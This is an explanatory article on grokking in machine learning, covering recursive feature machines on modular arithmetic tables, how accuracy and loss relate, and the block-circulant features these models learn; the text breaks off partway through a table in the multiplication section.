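# Can feature learning alone produce sharp transitions in performance, and does the training loss predict when they occur?

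## The task, the models and the measurements

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a machine-learning model has fitted its training data. In the clearest cases, the model answers every training example correctly early on but does no better than chance on examples kept out of training. After a long period with no visible improvement, its accuracy on the unseen examples climbs to nearly 100%, sometimes within a small part of the training run, even though the training data have not changed. One possible explanation is that the model was slowly changing how it represents its inputs (feature learning), and that the better features affected its answers only late in training. Researchers disagree about whether feature learning is enough to cause such an abrupt rise, and whether the training loss, or any other number available during training, indicates when the rise will come.

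### Filling in a table

Much of the evidence comes from modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. To add two numbers modulo p, add them as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by p. Modulo 3, for instance, 1 + 2 = 0. All the possible sums fit in a square table (mathematicians call it a Cayley table), and the learning problem is to fill in the cells that the model has not seen:

| a + b mod 3 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
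|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 2 | ? |
| a = 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The visible cells are the training set and the hidden ones are the test set. A person might notice that each row is the row above shifted by one place, and write 0 in the gap.

In *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024), the model receives the numbers in a less helpful form called one-hot encoding, where each number becomes a string of zeros with a single 1 marking its position. Modulo 3, the number 1 becomes 0 1 0 and the number 2 becomes 0 0 1, so the input for 1 + 2 is 0 1 0 0 0 1. The correct output is 1 0 0, which stands for zero. The main experiments use a modulus p of 61, so each input has 122 entries and each output has 61. There are 61 × 61 = 3,721 pairs to split between training and test, or 3,660 for division, because division by zero is undefined. A random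 guess is right about 1.6% of the time.

One-hot encoding strips out the order of the numbers, so 5 is no closer to 6 than to 40. In most learning problems, similar inputs have similar outputs, and a method that copies the nearest known example does reasonably well with enough data. Here, the nearest known examples are the pairs that share one number with the hidden pair, and their answers all differ from its answer, because changing only one of the numbers always changes the sum. Mallinar and colleagues point out that the table can be completed in many ways and that no simple principle, such as smoothness, picks out the right one.

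Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported grokking in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on tables of this kind. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely rose until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. On a time axis marked in powers of ten, that rise looks abrupt. But it may have taken up most of the run's steps, so the example is better evidence for delay than for suddenness.

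The delay also depended heavily on how much of the table was in the training set. For a table of ways to rearrange five objects, with 25–30% of the cells in the training set, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves moved roughly together. For one of the more complicated operations, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

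Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Its test accuracy rose to near 100% after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also induced grokking on tasks involving images, language and molecules, though they had to set up the conditions deliberately.

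### Accuracy and loss

A classifier gives every possible answer a score and predicts the answer with the highest one. Accuracy is the share of examples it predicts correctly. Loss is a penalty computed from the scores, so it depends on how far off they are. The four quantities to follow are training accuracy and training loss, computed on the training examples, and test accuracy and test loss, computed on the test examples.

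They do not have to move together, and researchers differ over which ones define grokking. Power and colleagues described it in terms of accuracy. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a training loss that falls much earlier than the test loss, on the grounds that "loss, not accuracy, guides training dynamics". The choice matters even for the division run, where during the long wait the test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then began to fall.

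Two kinds of loss are common. Squared loss is the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the correct one-hot output. Cross-entropy turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. The table below shows both losses for one example with three possible answers, of which A is correct. For simplicity, both calculations use the probabilities as scores.

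| Probability of A, B, C | Prediction | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.50, 0.48 | B | 0% | 3.91 | 1.44 |
| 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 | B | 0% | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | A | 100% | 1.08 | 0.65 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | A | 100% | 0.02 | 0.0006 |

From the first row to the second, the probability of the correct answer grows sixteenfold, but accuracy stays at 0%. A further increase of two percentage points in the third row brings accuracy to 100%. If many test examples cross the threshold for a correct prediction at about the same time, the accuracy curve jumps even though the underlying scores have been improving steadily. A jump in accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that anything inside the model changed suddenly. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, advises that grokking experiments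 also report continuous quantities such as cross-entropy.

If every training example were like the third row, a model would have 100% training accuracy, but its cross-entropy would be barely below the 1.10 it would get by assigning a probability of one third to each answer. Training could still reduce the loss a lot. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, because that would take a probability of exactly 1, which finite scores cannot produce. Squared loss reaches zero when the scores match the correct outputs exactly, which is called interpolation. Zero squared loss therefore guarantees perfect accuracy, but a model can have perfect accuracy without zero loss of either kind. A paper that says a model had "fitted" its training data before it generalized may mean perfect accuracy or a loss at or near zero, so it helps to check which.

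*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes a small mathematical model in which the quantities can get far apart. The data have two possible labels, +1 and −1. One faint "core" feature always agrees with the label. Many "nuisance" features are unrelated to it, but in a finite training set they correlate with the labels by chance, which helps the model memorize. On a new example, the model's output is θ times the correct label plus random noise of typical size ‖w‖, where θ measures how much the model uses the core feature and ‖w‖ is the overall size of its weights on the nuisance features. A prediction counts as correct if its sign is right, so test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The expected squared test loss is (1 − θ)² + ‖w‖².

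If θ is 0.1 and ‖w‖ is 0.05, accuracy is about 98%, but the loss is 0.81, not much better than the loss of 1 for a model that always outputs zero. If θ is 1, so that the model uses the core feature at full strength, but ‖w‖ is also 1, accuracy is only 84%. Gning and Dohmatob therefore treat fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy as "distinct events", each with its own timing.

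### Kernel machines and feature learning

A kernel machine is a model that predicts by comparison. It stores the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, measures the similarity k between a new input x and each of them, and takes a weighted sum:

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

The similarity formula k is called the kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical inputs and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. Fitting the model means finding the weights α. For squared loss, this can be done by solving n linear equations in n unknowns, without gradual training. When the equations have a solution, the fitted model reproduces every training label exactly.

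Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, describe the procedure as linear regression after a transformation of the data. The transformed inputs are the model's features. In a standard kernel machine, the features are fixed in the sense that the choice of k determines the transformation before the model uses any labels, and the data determine only the weights.

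This is a serious handicap on the modular addition table. With the usual kernels, the similarity of two one-hot pairs depends only on how many positions they agree in. A hidden pair agrees with any training pair in at most one position, so its score for each answer is a constant plus one contribution from the visible cells in its row and another from those in its column. None of those cells holds the right answer. Such a model can fit the visible cells perfectly but has no good way to fill in the rest. Mallinar and colleagues, in slides for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, state that standard kernels do not generalize on this task.

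Feature learning removes the restriction. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use the term for a change in a network's internal representations during training. To illustrate it, they trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, one with its first layer frozen at its random starting values and the other with every layer trained. Both fitted the training images equally well, so comparing their training fit would not have distinguished them. But the fully trained network made far fewer errors on test images, and its first layer had come to emphasize the pixels where glasses sit.

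Feature learning can greatly reduce the number of examples a model needs when the target depends on only one direction in the input. Kumar and colleagues consider inputs with D coordinates and a target of ½(β·x)², which depends on the input only through β·x, a weighted sum of the coordinates. A model with fixed features that do not encode β has to allow for every squared coordinate and every product of two coordinates. There are D(D + 1)/2 of these terms, or 5,050 when D is 100, so the model needs on the order of D² examples. A model that can align its features with β needs only on the order of D examples, because β has D entries. Ignoring constants, when D is 100 the first model needs 10,000 examples and the second needs 100.

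At intermediate dataset sizes, there is too little data for the fixed features but enough for the learned ones. Kumar and colleagues look for grokking in this range. They propose that a network may begin in the lazy regime, where its features hardly change and it behaves like a kernel machine. There it fits the training set but performs poorly on test data. If it later enters the rich regime, where its features change substantially, test performance can improve long after the training loss has become low.

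### Sufficient, necessary, predictable

To ask whether feature learning "explains" a sharp transition is to run together several claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that feature learning is sufficient, meaning that a change in features can produce the jump on its own. This is hard to test in ordinary neural networks because the features, the output layer and the training loss all change at the same time. Mallinar and colleagues built a kernel machine whose features improve while its training loss is zero at every step, and its test accuracy still goes from near zero to 100%. A single case like this can show that feature learning is enough in that setting, but not that it always produces a jump, since features may also improve in ways that raise accuracy smoothly.

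Whether sharp transitions require feature learning is a separate question, and a jump in a model with fixed features would show that they don't. Grokking is delayed generalization, which can still be gradual. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, report grokking even in linear regression, so late generalization does not require feature learning. A model can also improve abruptly without first fitting a training set. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks to report whether a few relevant bits in a long string contain an even or odd number of −1s. In their main experiments, every step used fresh examples, so there was no fixed training set to memorize, but the error still stayed near chance for a long time before dropping quickly.

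The idea of a progress measure also comes from that work. Barak and colleagues showed that during the apparent standstill the networks were making steady progress "invisible to loss and error metrics", and that other quantities could reveal it. Nanda and colleagues define hidden progress measures as metrics that precede a sharp transition, have a causal link to it and vary more smoothly than performance does. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, researchers usually work out the mechanism of the finished model first, derive a measure from it, and then compute that measure on earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model). The resulting curve may explain convincingly what happened, but nobody could have drawn it in time to predict the transition.

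A forecast has to meet a stricter standard. It may use only what is available beforehand: the training data, the model's current state, the record of the run so far and perhaps experience from earlier runs. It may also use the test loss so far, if some labelled examples can be held out from training. The forecast must predict a time, or at least a window, using a rule chosen before the outcome is known. A steady rise in some measurement suggests that something is changing, but it can't be used to predict when the transition will happen without a threshold.

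The training loss may fail this test. If it is exactly zero at every step, it has the same value ten steps before the jump as one step before, so no rule that uses that value alone can distinguish the two. In a neural network the training loss usually keeps changing, if only slightly, and experiments are needed to determine whether those changes carry any information about timing.

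## A kernel machine that jumps from chance to perfect accuracy at zero training loss

Gradient descent changes a neural network's weights in response to its errors on the training data, so a network whose training loss was exactly zero from the start would learn nothing from that data. A recursive feature machine (RFM) can still learn at zero training loss. It fits the training data exactly, finds which input directions the fitted model responds to, reweights the inputs accordingly and fits the data again. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues introduced the algorithm in their 2022 work on feature learning, and Mallinar and colleagues later used it to fill in modular arithmetic tables.

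### One pass through the loop

An RFM stores its features in a square matrix M, the feature matrix, with one row and one column for each input entry. For arithmetic modulo 61, M is 122 × 122. It starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the inputs unchanged.

M affects the model through the kernel k. For two inputs x and x′, Mallinar and colleagues use one of two formulas:

Quadratic: k(x, x′; M) = (xᵀMx′)²

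Gaussian: k(x, x′; M) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′) / L), with L = 2.5

The bandwidth L controls how quickly similarity decreases with distance. Putting M into either formula has the same effect as multiplying every input by the square root of M and then using the ordinary kernel.

While M is the identity matrix, the model is an ordinary kernel machine, and the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many positions match. The quadratic kernel equals 4 for two identical pairs of numbers, 1 for pairs that agree in one position and 0 for pairs that agree in neither. The Gaussian kernel equals 1, about 0.45 and about 0.20 in the same cases. With a different M, similarity can depend on more than matches. For the pairs (a, b) and (c, d), xᵀMx′ is the sum of the four entries of M that link a with c, a with d, b with c and b with d. If these entries are large, the kernel's value is large even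 if the two pairs have no number in common.

Each iteration begins with exact kernel regression. Let K be the table of similarities between all n training inputs under the current M, and let Y contain their correct one-hot outputs. The algorithm solves for the weights:

α = K⁻¹Y

The predictor is the usual weighted sum of similarities, now computed with M. Each weight αᵢ is a list of 61 numbers, one for each possible answer. The regression doesn't penalize large weights, so the predictor reproduces every training label, apart from rounding error.

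The next step is to compute the average gradient outer product (AGOP) of this predictor:

G = (1/n) [J(x₁)J(x₁)ᵀ + J(x₂)J(x₂)ᵀ + … + J(xₙ)J(xₙ)ᵀ]

Here, J(xᵢ) is a table of derivatives that records how much each output would change if each input entry changed slightly. The data inputs contain only zeros and ones, but the kernel formulas also work for values in between, so the derivatives exist. In *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) explains that a diagonal entry of G measures how strongly one input entry affects the outputs, averaged over the training data, while an off-diagonal entry measures how similarly the outputs respond to two different input entries. If an input entry never affects the outputs, its row and column in G are all zeros, and the next fit ignores it.

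Finally, the algorithm takes the square root of the AGOP (the matrix that gives G when multiplied by itself) as the new feature matrix:

M ← G^(1/2)

It then discards the old weights α and starts again with exact regression. Other powers are possible, but Mallinar and colleagues use the square root in all their experiments. The loop uses no gradient descent, learning rate or random starting weights.

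A simpler version of the algorithm shows how the features can improve while the training error stays at zero. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024), in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, analyzed RFMs whose predictor is linear. Suppose that the correct rule is y = x₂ and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with the label 2. Many combinations of weights fit this example. A linear RFM that reweights each coordinate separately would start with the smallest weights that fit, and then proceed as follows:

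| Iteration | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Prediction for (1, 2) | Prediction for (1, 0) | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 2 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 2 | 0.06 | 1.03 |

The prediction for the training example is correct in every row, but the weights still approach the correct rule, because the coordinate with more influence in one fit gets a larger scale in the next. The error on the unseen input (1, 0), where the correct prediction is 0, shrinks from the first step with no plateau or jump. Feature learning at zero training loss therefore does not always produce a sharp transition.

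### Eight flat iterations

Mallinar and colleagues ran the RFM with the quadratic kernel for 30 iterations on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Training loss was numerically zero and training accuracy was 100% at every iteration. For about the first eight iterations, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed high and roughly constant. Then test loss fell steeply and test accuracy rose to 100%.

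"Steeply" here means within a few of the 30 iterations. Each RFM iteration solves the whole regression problem from scratch, so the number of iterations isn't comparable to the number of gradient steps in neural network training.

The test loss and test accuracy did not always start to improve at the same time. In an example that used addition modulo 59, the test loss started to improve around iteration 10, and accuracy jumped a few iterations later. Mallinar and colleagues write that the test loss cannot predict the transition because it "remains constant in initial iterations". It was constant in those iterations, but it began to fall just before the jump. At iteration 11, a person watching the test loss would have had reason to expect better accuracy soon, although they could not have been sure how far the loss would fall.

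In another experiment, Mallinar and colleagues trained a single RFM on two tasks at once, x + y and x² + y² modulo 61, with an extra input bit indicating which to solve. It used the Gaussian kernel and 80% of the data for training. Its overall test loss and accuracy changed sharply twice because it learned the two tasks at different iterations. Training loss could not have distinguished the two changes, and the first drop in overall test loss would not have shown when the second would occur.

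These results are strong evidence that feature learning alone can produce a sharp transition, because only M carries over from one iteration to the next. With the kernel and the training data fixed, M determines the weights α, and M and α together determine every prediction. If test accuracy changes between two iterations, M must have changed in a way that affects predictions on the test examples. Mallinar and colleagues found that M gradually develops a striped, block-circulant pattern while test performance is flat. They count this gradual change as evidence against a switch from lazy to rich training, at least for this model.

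The result also means that a general theory of grokking cannot depend on gradient descent or anything else that an RFM lacks, although a theory that does may be correct for neural networks.

A model can contain useful information about features even when its predictions are poor. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that this can happen when the target depends on only a few directions in the input. The first kernel fit mostly captures the simpler part of the target, so it can predict poorly, but its AGOP already identifies the relevant directions, and one RFM update amplifies them. The theorem does not directly explain the modular arithmetic results, since Mallinar and colleagues found that the features learned there do not reduce to a few directions.

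### Is the jump a mirage?

A sudden rise in accuracy can come from the way researchers score a model. Earlier studies of large language models had reported "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in smaller models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the underlying performance often improves smoothly with scale, and that all-or-nothing metrics make this improvement look like a jump.

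Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is correct. If each digit has an independent 50% chance of being correct, the whole answer will be correct about 3% of the time. This rises to 33% at 80% per digit and 77% at 95%. Whole-answer accuracy would therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise rapidly, even if per-digit accuracy improved at a constant rate. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with continuous metrics, most of the curves became smooth. They also acknowledged that some real discontinuities could exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

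Mallinar and colleagues argue that the RFM's jump is not a mirage of this kind, because the test loss also stayed flat and then dropped. In a mirage, the test loss would have fallen gradually while accuracy stayed near zero.

Mallinar and colleagues' test loss is an average over all 61 outputs, only one of which corresponds to the correct answer. Changes in the other 60 scores could have hidden a steady rise in the score for the correct answer. To check, they plotted the loss for the correct output alone. It closely followed the total loss, staying flat at first and then falling sharply.

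This is a good answer to the claim that the jump comes only from measuring accuracy, but it does not show that every continuous measure of test performance would be flat. For example, if the correct answer's score rose from 0 to 0.01, its squared loss would fall by only 2%, which would be hard to see on a plot. The correct answer's rank among the 61 scores might also improve before either loss changes visibly.

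Mallinar and colleagues concede that the mirage explanation may be right about jumps that appear as the amount of training data increases. For addition modulo 97, they trained Gaussian-kernel RFMs on different fractions of the addition table for 30 iterations, by which time all had converged. Final test accuracy rose fairly sharply at a training fraction of about 25%, but final test loss improved gradually as the fraction grew. The same task can therefore have a real jump during training and a merely apparent one as the amount of data increases. These experiments cannot test for jumps with model size, because a kernel machine behaves like an infinitely wide neural network and has no size to vary.

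For language models, later evidence points in both directions:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, with two continuous metrics as well as accuracy. One was the probability assigned to the correct choice, and the other was the Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the predicted probabilities. All three showed a sudden improvement at a similar point.
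- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) looked at how results vary between training runs. On an addition task, the runs formed two separate groups, one successful and one not. The groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous error score, based on the worst-predicted token in each answer.
- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-evaluation of two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that the early work on emergent abilities had described.

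None of these studies involves an RFM, but they suggest that researchers need to check continuous metrics case by case, because only some of the evidence supports jumps.

### What zero training loss can hide

Mallinar and colleagues also say that the training loss does not predict the transition. For an RFM, this is true by construction, because the algorithm sets the training loss to zero at every iteration. The real finding is that the features and test performance still change, so a constant training loss does not mean learning has finished.

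The transition is predictable from the training data, because those data and the current M determine the next M. One could find out when an RFM will generalize by running the remaining iterations and checking its accuracy on some test examples. The open question is whether a simpler number, available earlier or with less computation, gives the same information.

One candidate comes from Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*. They start from an ordinary neural network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Take one of its layers and let W be the layer's weight matrix, hᵢ the layer's input for training example i, gᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to that input and λ the strength of the penalty. When training has converged, the theorem says that:

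WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) (g₁h₁ᵀ + g₂h₂ᵀ + … + gₙhₙᵀ)

The proof uses the fact that, at convergence, the gradient of the penalized loss with respect to W is zero, so the gradient of the penalty (λW) and the gradient of the training loss cancel out. Multiplying that equation by Wᵀ and rearranging gives the theorem. The left-hand side, WᵀW, plays the same role in a network as M does in an RFM.

The theorem is relevant even to a model with no training error. A kernel machine with a small penalty λ has small training errors, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that each weight αᵢ equals the error on example i divided by nλ. As λ approaches zero, so do the errors, but their ratio does not have to. The weights α therefore keep information that disappears from the training loss.

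Boix-Adsera and colleagues use the theorem to build an alternative update for the feature matrix, and then compare it with the AGOP update. For kernels that depend on xᵀMx′, such as the quadratic one, the two formulas have the same structure and differ only in how they weight pairs of training examples. They conclude that one can view the original RFM as attempting to minimize the kernel machine's loss plus a penalty on the size of its features. If the model fits its data exactly, an objective of this kind takes the form:

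trace(YᵀK⁻¹Y) + trace(M)

The first term measures how large a function the model needs to fit the labels with its current features, and the second measures the size of the features. Either term can change while the training loss is zero.

In the linear example, the sum of the weights (the last column of the table) falls from 1.20 to 1.03 while the training error remains zero. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy prove that when a linear RFM stops changing, it has reached a critical point of an explicit objective, subject to fitting the data exactly. For the version in the table, that objective is essentially the sum of the absolute weights. On this view, an RFM does have a quantity to minimize, and the training loss is the part of it that is always zero.

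This objection weakens the contrast between RFMs and neural networks. If the AGOP update implicitly favors small norms, an RFM may have its own counterpart to weight decay. That possibility challenges Mallinar and colleagues' argument that explanations based on the size of a network's weights cannot account for grokking in RFMs.

The evidence for this reading is incomplete. The comparison covers the quadratic kernel but not the Gaussian one. For addition modulo 61, Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that the two ways of weighting pairs of examples were almost exactly proportional (R² = 0.987), but they measured this at the final iteration, after the model had generalized, and not during the flat iterations, which are the ones that matter for prediction. They also constructed a dataset on which the AGOP was nearly unrelated to a trained network's features (cosine similarity below 0.07), while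 their own formula matched those features closely (0.994).

Leave-one-out error is another candidate. It measures how well the model predicts each training label when fitted to all the other examples. In kernel regression, the error on the missing example i equals αᵢ divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹, so there is no need to refit the model for each example. The measure needs no test data and can be large even when the training loss is zero. But in an RFM, the missing example has already influenced M in earlier iterations, so the estimate might be too low. A stricter version would rerun the entire loop without that example. Even an accurate estimate might only reproduce the test loss, which stays flat for eight iterations and gives only a short warning before the jump.

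Neither Mallinar and colleagues nor Boix-Adsera and colleagues test whether the norm-based objective or leave-one-out error predicts the transition. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a different measure for predicting grokking, based on a model's internal representations, but leaves open the empirical question of how it relates to the RFM results.

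### The same jump with a different update

To test whether the sharp transition depends on something specific to the AGOP, Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP update with the one derived from their theorem and kept the rest of the loop unchanged. If it did, we could learn less from it about feature learning in general.

The researchers trained both versions on half of the addition table modulo 61 for 75 iterations. Both generalized late and reached 100% test accuracy. Although the two versions had the same training examples, they produced different feature matrices, both with block-circulant structure. The simplest form of the new update was less robust and often failed to converge on modular arithmetic, so the researchers blended each new feature matrix with the previous one.

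They also tested a task without modular arithmetic, sparse parity, which is the even-or-odd task that Barak and colleagues gave to neural networks. With 50 entries, 4 of them relevant, there are 230,300 possible sets of relevant entries. No single entry, pair or group of three is informative about the label, so a learner gets little credit for a partly correct guess.

With 50,000 training examples, both versions of the RFM identified the relevant entries within 5 iterations. With only 25,000, the new version went through a sharp transition similar to the one that Boix-Adsera and colleagues describe for neural networks. It needs much simpler features here than for modular arithmetic, since it only has to amplify four inputs and suppress the other 46. But the new version became unstable on this task if the researchers kept iterating after it had converged, so they had to stop it early.

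These experiments make it less likely that the jump is an artifact of one formula or one task. They are weaker evidence about training loss, because the algorithm in this paper can include a penalty that leaves small training errors. They are also not independent replications, since Neil Mallinar and Mikhail Belkin co-authored both papers.

### Noisy labels and missing examples

The RFM's success on clean arithmetic tables does not make it a reliable substitute for a neural network. In a master's thesis that Belkin co-advised, Pasternak reproduced the original results and then corrupted the training data.

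In the experiments on label noise, Pasternak trained neural networks and RFMs on half of each table modulo 61, with between 2% and 32% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. The neural networks' test accuracy stayed above 80%, but the RFM's fell quickly, and the gap reached 68 percentage points at 32% noise.

Pasternak traced the problem to the features. He fitted a kernel machine to the first-layer features of a neural network trained with 16% label noise, and the kernel machine's test accuracy was close to perfect at every noise level. Kernel regression could therefore be accurate despite wrong labels if it had good features, but the AGOP did not produce them. A plausible reason is that an exact fit has to reproduce the wrong labels along with the right ones, so the AGOP partly measures the directions the model uses to fit the wrong labels.

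RFMs also did worse than neural networks when the training set was unbalanced. Pasternak drew examples with replacement and, in some experiments, made certain pairs more likely, such as those in which both numbers were divisible by 3. The RFM still reached perfect training accuracy, but its test accuracy was lower even when every pair was equally likely to be drawn. The neural networks were largely unaffected.

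Drawing with replacement produces duplicates, so the training set contains fewer distinct examples, and this mattered more than the imbalance. Pasternak found that removing the duplicates made almost no difference, and that the RFM's test accuracy rose roughly in line with the number of distinct examples. This fits the threshold Mallinar and colleagues found at a training fraction of about 25%, since duplicates leave more of the table uncovered. It also illustrates that perfect training performance indicates little about whether an RFM will generalize, because even runs that never generalize can fit the training set.

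Pasternak's proposed remedy, the K-Inverse-RFM, fits the regression to K⁻¹Y instead of the labels Y. This target expresses each label as a combination of training examples and is meant to let the different answers share features. The model also uses a larger penalty on the weights and averages the AGOPs from recent iterations, giving more influence to those with lower training loss. On average, these changes closed 64% of the gap between RFMs and neural networks on noisy data, and the new model performed about as well as the networks up to about 14% noise. On data drawn with replacement, it improved on the standard RFM by as much as 53 percentage points. But its training loss is no longer zero by design, and the algorithm uses that loss to choose its features, so its success does not add to the evidence for sharp transitions at zero loss.

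The encoding of the numbers also matters. Pasternak replaced the one-hot inputs with a shorter code, which represents each number by its remainders after division by, for example, 3, 5 and 7. With this code, both the standard RFM and the neural network did poorly on several of the tasks and performed best in their first or second pass through the data. The K-Inverse-RFM, which uses a modified target, kept improving for 5 to 20 iterations and beat the neural network in five of six comparisons.

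Even with clean labels and one-hot inputs, the choice of training examples can prevent generalization. Pasternak removed groups of examples from the multiplication table, such as all pairs containing an odd or an even number, and the neural network outperformed the RFM in six out of seven cases. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) finds, more specifically, that an RFM can fail if the training set is too symmetric.

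## The shape of the learned features and why it solves the task

When an RFM has learned addition or subtraction, its feature matrix M shows a pattern of stripes. Mallinar and colleagues describe the final matrix as four blocks:

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| **First number** | A | Cᵀ |
| **Second number** | C | A |

For arithmetic modulo 61, each block is a 61 × 61 matrix. The A blocks compare the first numbers of two pairs with each other, and the second numbers with each other. They have one value on the main diagonal and another everywhere else, so they encode only whether two numbers are identical, which the original one-hot inputs already encoded.

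C therefore contains what the model has learned about arithmetic. It links the second number of one pair to the first number of another. Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped, so it adds nothing new. C is approximately circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. The rows (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2) form a small circulant matrix. Each value fills one wrapped diagonal, and these diagonals look like stripes in a picture of a larger matrix. A perfect 61 × 61 circulant matrix contains at most 61 different values in its 3,721 cells.

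Mallinar and colleagues exclude degenerate cases, such as a block whose entries are all the same. They also use "circulant" loosely, for blocks with stripes along the anti-diagonals (Hankel matrices) as well. The direction of the stripes depends on the operation. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, which reproduces the block-circulant features, relates the stripes for addition to symmetries of the task. Swapping the two numbers and then moving k from one to the other turns (a, b) into (b − k, a + k), which has the same sum. Each k corresponds to one wrapped diagonal. The equivalent symmetries of subtraction also negate both numbers, so they correspond to anti-diagonals.

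### Where the stripes come from and what they do

A short calculation shows why a model that can add would have an AGOP of this shape. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the entries of the two one-hot codes, and suppose the model's score for the answer ℓ is the sum of uᵢvⱼ over all i and j that add up to ℓ. At a training pair (a, b), this score responds to changes in only two entries, u at position ℓ − b and v at position ℓ − a, so it contributes to the entry of C that links those positions. The distance between them is the same for every ℓ, so as ℓ runs through all possible answers, the pair (a, b) fills one complete wrapped diagonal of C.

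The height of each stripe is then proportional to the number of training pairs with a particular difference a − b. If the training set is a random half of the table modulo 61, each stripe gets about 30 pairs, give or take 4, so the stripes have different heights. With the whole table, every stripe would get 61 pairs and the block would be constant. This calculation assumes a model that has already learned to add, so it explains why the stripes persist but not how they form.

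Stripes of unequal height help because they make pairs with the same sum look similar. With the quadratic kernel, the similarity of (a, b) and (c, d) is the square of a sum of four entries of M. Two come from the A blocks and matter little unless the pairs share a number. The other two come from C and Cᵀ, and one depends only on c − b and the other only on a − d.

If the two pairs have the same sum, c − b equals a − d, so both entries come from the same stripe. For example, (5, 9) and (6, 8) both add up to 14, and c − b = 6 − 9 = −3 and a − d = 5 − 8 = −3. For (5, 9) and (6, 10), which have different sums, the differences are −3 and −5, so the entries come from two different stripes.

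Adding an entry to itself and squaring gives a larger result, on average, than adding two unrelated entries and squaring. If the stripe heights average zero and the A blocks are left out, pairs with the same sum are on average 2(p − 1)/(p − 2) times as similar as pairs with different sums, or about twice as similar for p = 61. A constant block is technically circulant but useless, because all its stripes have the same height and so it makes no difference whether the two entries come from the same stripe.

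Mallinar and colleagues found that standard kernel machines also generalize when given random circulant features. This is direct evidence that the circulant pattern matters more than the exact values.

### Multiplication in a different order

The feature matrices for multiplication and division have the same four blocks, but Mallinar and colleagues saw no obvious pattern inside the off-diagonal blocks. The stripes appeared only after they rearranged the rows and columns.

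The rearrangement uses a modular version of the logarithm. Ordinary logarithms turn multiplication into addition, because log(ab) = log a + log b. Every prime p has at least one generator, a number g whose powers include every nonzero number modulo p. The discrete logarithm of a nonzero number a is the exponent k for which g^k = a modulo p.

The powers of 2 modulo 5, starting from 2⁰, are 1, 2, 4 and 3 (2³ is 8, which leaves a remainder of 3), so 2 is a generator. We can multiply 4 by 3 by adding their logarithms, 2 and 3, to get 5. Powers of 2 repeat every four steps modulo 5, so 2⁵ is the same as 2¹, and the answer is 2. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

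For addition, an entry of C depends on the difference between its column number and its row number. For multiplication, it should depend on their ratio modulo p. Suppose that ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 3 have the values s, t, u and v. In the usual order, the block for p = 5 looks like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | s | t | v | u |
| **2** | v | s | u | t |
| **3** | t | u | s | v |
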